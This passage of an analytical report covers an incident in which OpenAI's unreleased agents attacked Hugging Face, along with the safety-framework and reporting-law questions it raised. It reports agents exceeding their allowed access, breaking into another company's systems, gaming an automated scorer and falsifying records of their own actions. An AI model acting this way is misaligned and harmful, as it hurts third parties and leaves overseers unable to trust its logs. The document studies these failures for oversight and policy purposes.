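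METR found that the tests had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI could argue that the research model's use was not large-scale because only a few employees used it, but a rule that counts human users can fail to cover a model that a handful of researchers run in thousands of copies. Outsiders could not have found the problem by comparing published documents either, because companies publish system cards for models they release, and OpenAI never intended to release this one.

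### Whether the models had reached the Critical threshold

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI should already have halted work on the models. Under the framework, a model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

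Johnson thought that, on a plain reading, the July models met the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

But Johnson also saw room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents exploited covered "all severity levels". The framework defines the capability of a model, but the agents worked as a group and achieved results that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore miss a danger that appears only when hundreds cooperate.

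OpenAI's own account supports the critics. The company wrote in its technical report that the incident showed that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". That is close to the framework's second definition, although the agents also relied on passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online.

If a model was Critical, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Calvin took this to mean that the safeguards had to be in place before development continued. Read literally, the clause required OpenAI only to specify them, so the company could have resumed development after describing them in a document, before putting them in place.

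The duty to halt also depended on a designation that OpenAI made itself. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI promised to review the matter under the framework after its investigation. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, a spokesperson did not answer directly. While the designation was undecided, outsiders could not trigger the duty to halt by pointing to the attack.

OpenAI later reached a clearer conclusion about a different model, confirming in September that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported on 18 August that OpenAI thought the upcoming model might have reached that threshold. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it was keeping its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale work continued.

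This does not settle the dispute over the July models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not Astra. Another unreleased model took part in the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. It was from Astra's family but was trained differently in its final stages.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury, death or enormous damage. The attack caused none of these, so it could have qualified only under the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer.

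Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why that category was also a doubtful fit. It covers only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. They thought the incident arguably met the test condition, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure that it met the deception condition, and they thought the risk condition was the hardest to meet.

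Evidence from August strengthens the case for deception. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and it is unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes it harder to argue that the incident revealed no increase in risk. Snow gave his view 16 days before either report appeared.

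Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company may need a full investigation to learn whether these conditions apply, although reports are meant to prompt such an investigation. Large developers also send summaries of internal-use risk to Cal OES, the emergency services office, but the state can learn from them only about dangers the company has already considered.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack. In a California Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, listed "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the Legislature's September 2025 analysis. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws have the same gap. Pho (2026) reports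 in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks California made a mistake by settling for a narrower law than the one he first proposed in 2024.

### Proposals to close the reporting gap

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The monitoring requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the late June case, in which agents took over only the developer's own systems.

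Arnold and Llerena propose a wider reporting duty. Companies would report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. Regulators would have the power to refine these categories and investigate. To limit the burden, companies could report less urgent events periodically and in confidence.

A wider reporting duty would have made little difference to how quickly the public learned of the July attack, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. The duty could have mattered more in May. If the law had required a report within 15 days of the forbidden internet access, the state would have heard by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. That would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognised that the access was reportable and a state official had known what to ask next.

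OpenAI's motives have drawn some suspicion because it supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the added costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary. That seems right, and a revenue threshold like the one already in SB 53 could spare the smallest firms. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

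### The company's report and the outside investigation

OpenAI's 37-page report and the 91-page outside investigation came out on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Both are outcome reviews of the same failure, but they address different questions.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
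| Main subject | The attack, missed warnings, the response and planned fixes | The agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation |
| Evidence | Internal records and outside security advisers | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, though OpenAI could redact non-public information |

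The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned fixes, and OpenAI chose the dates. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The company disclosed embarrassing facts, such as the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, which makes its account more credible. But outsiders can't tell what it may have left out, and omissions caused the same problem in the FBI's surveillance files.

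The outside investigation was still useful. In its technical report, OpenAI treated the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers, but METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Better protection for the answers would not have removed that motive. The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version checked only whether the answer was right, so an agent could have broken into another company and still passed.

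The two reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents falsified records used for oversight. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not resolve the question. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI now relies more heavily on automated monitors that read such records.

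METR also checked whether its evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message board activity.

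The three investigators had only six days on site, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR conceded that it could not rule out that their analysis was deliberately misleading. METR also acknowledged that it had made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

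A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where METR's *Brief independent investigation* also appeared, called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's own proposals for deeper inquiries. Investigators would search training data to count how often similar behaviour had occurred, which would show how common it was before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. They might also retrain models without parts of that data to see what had caused the behaviour.
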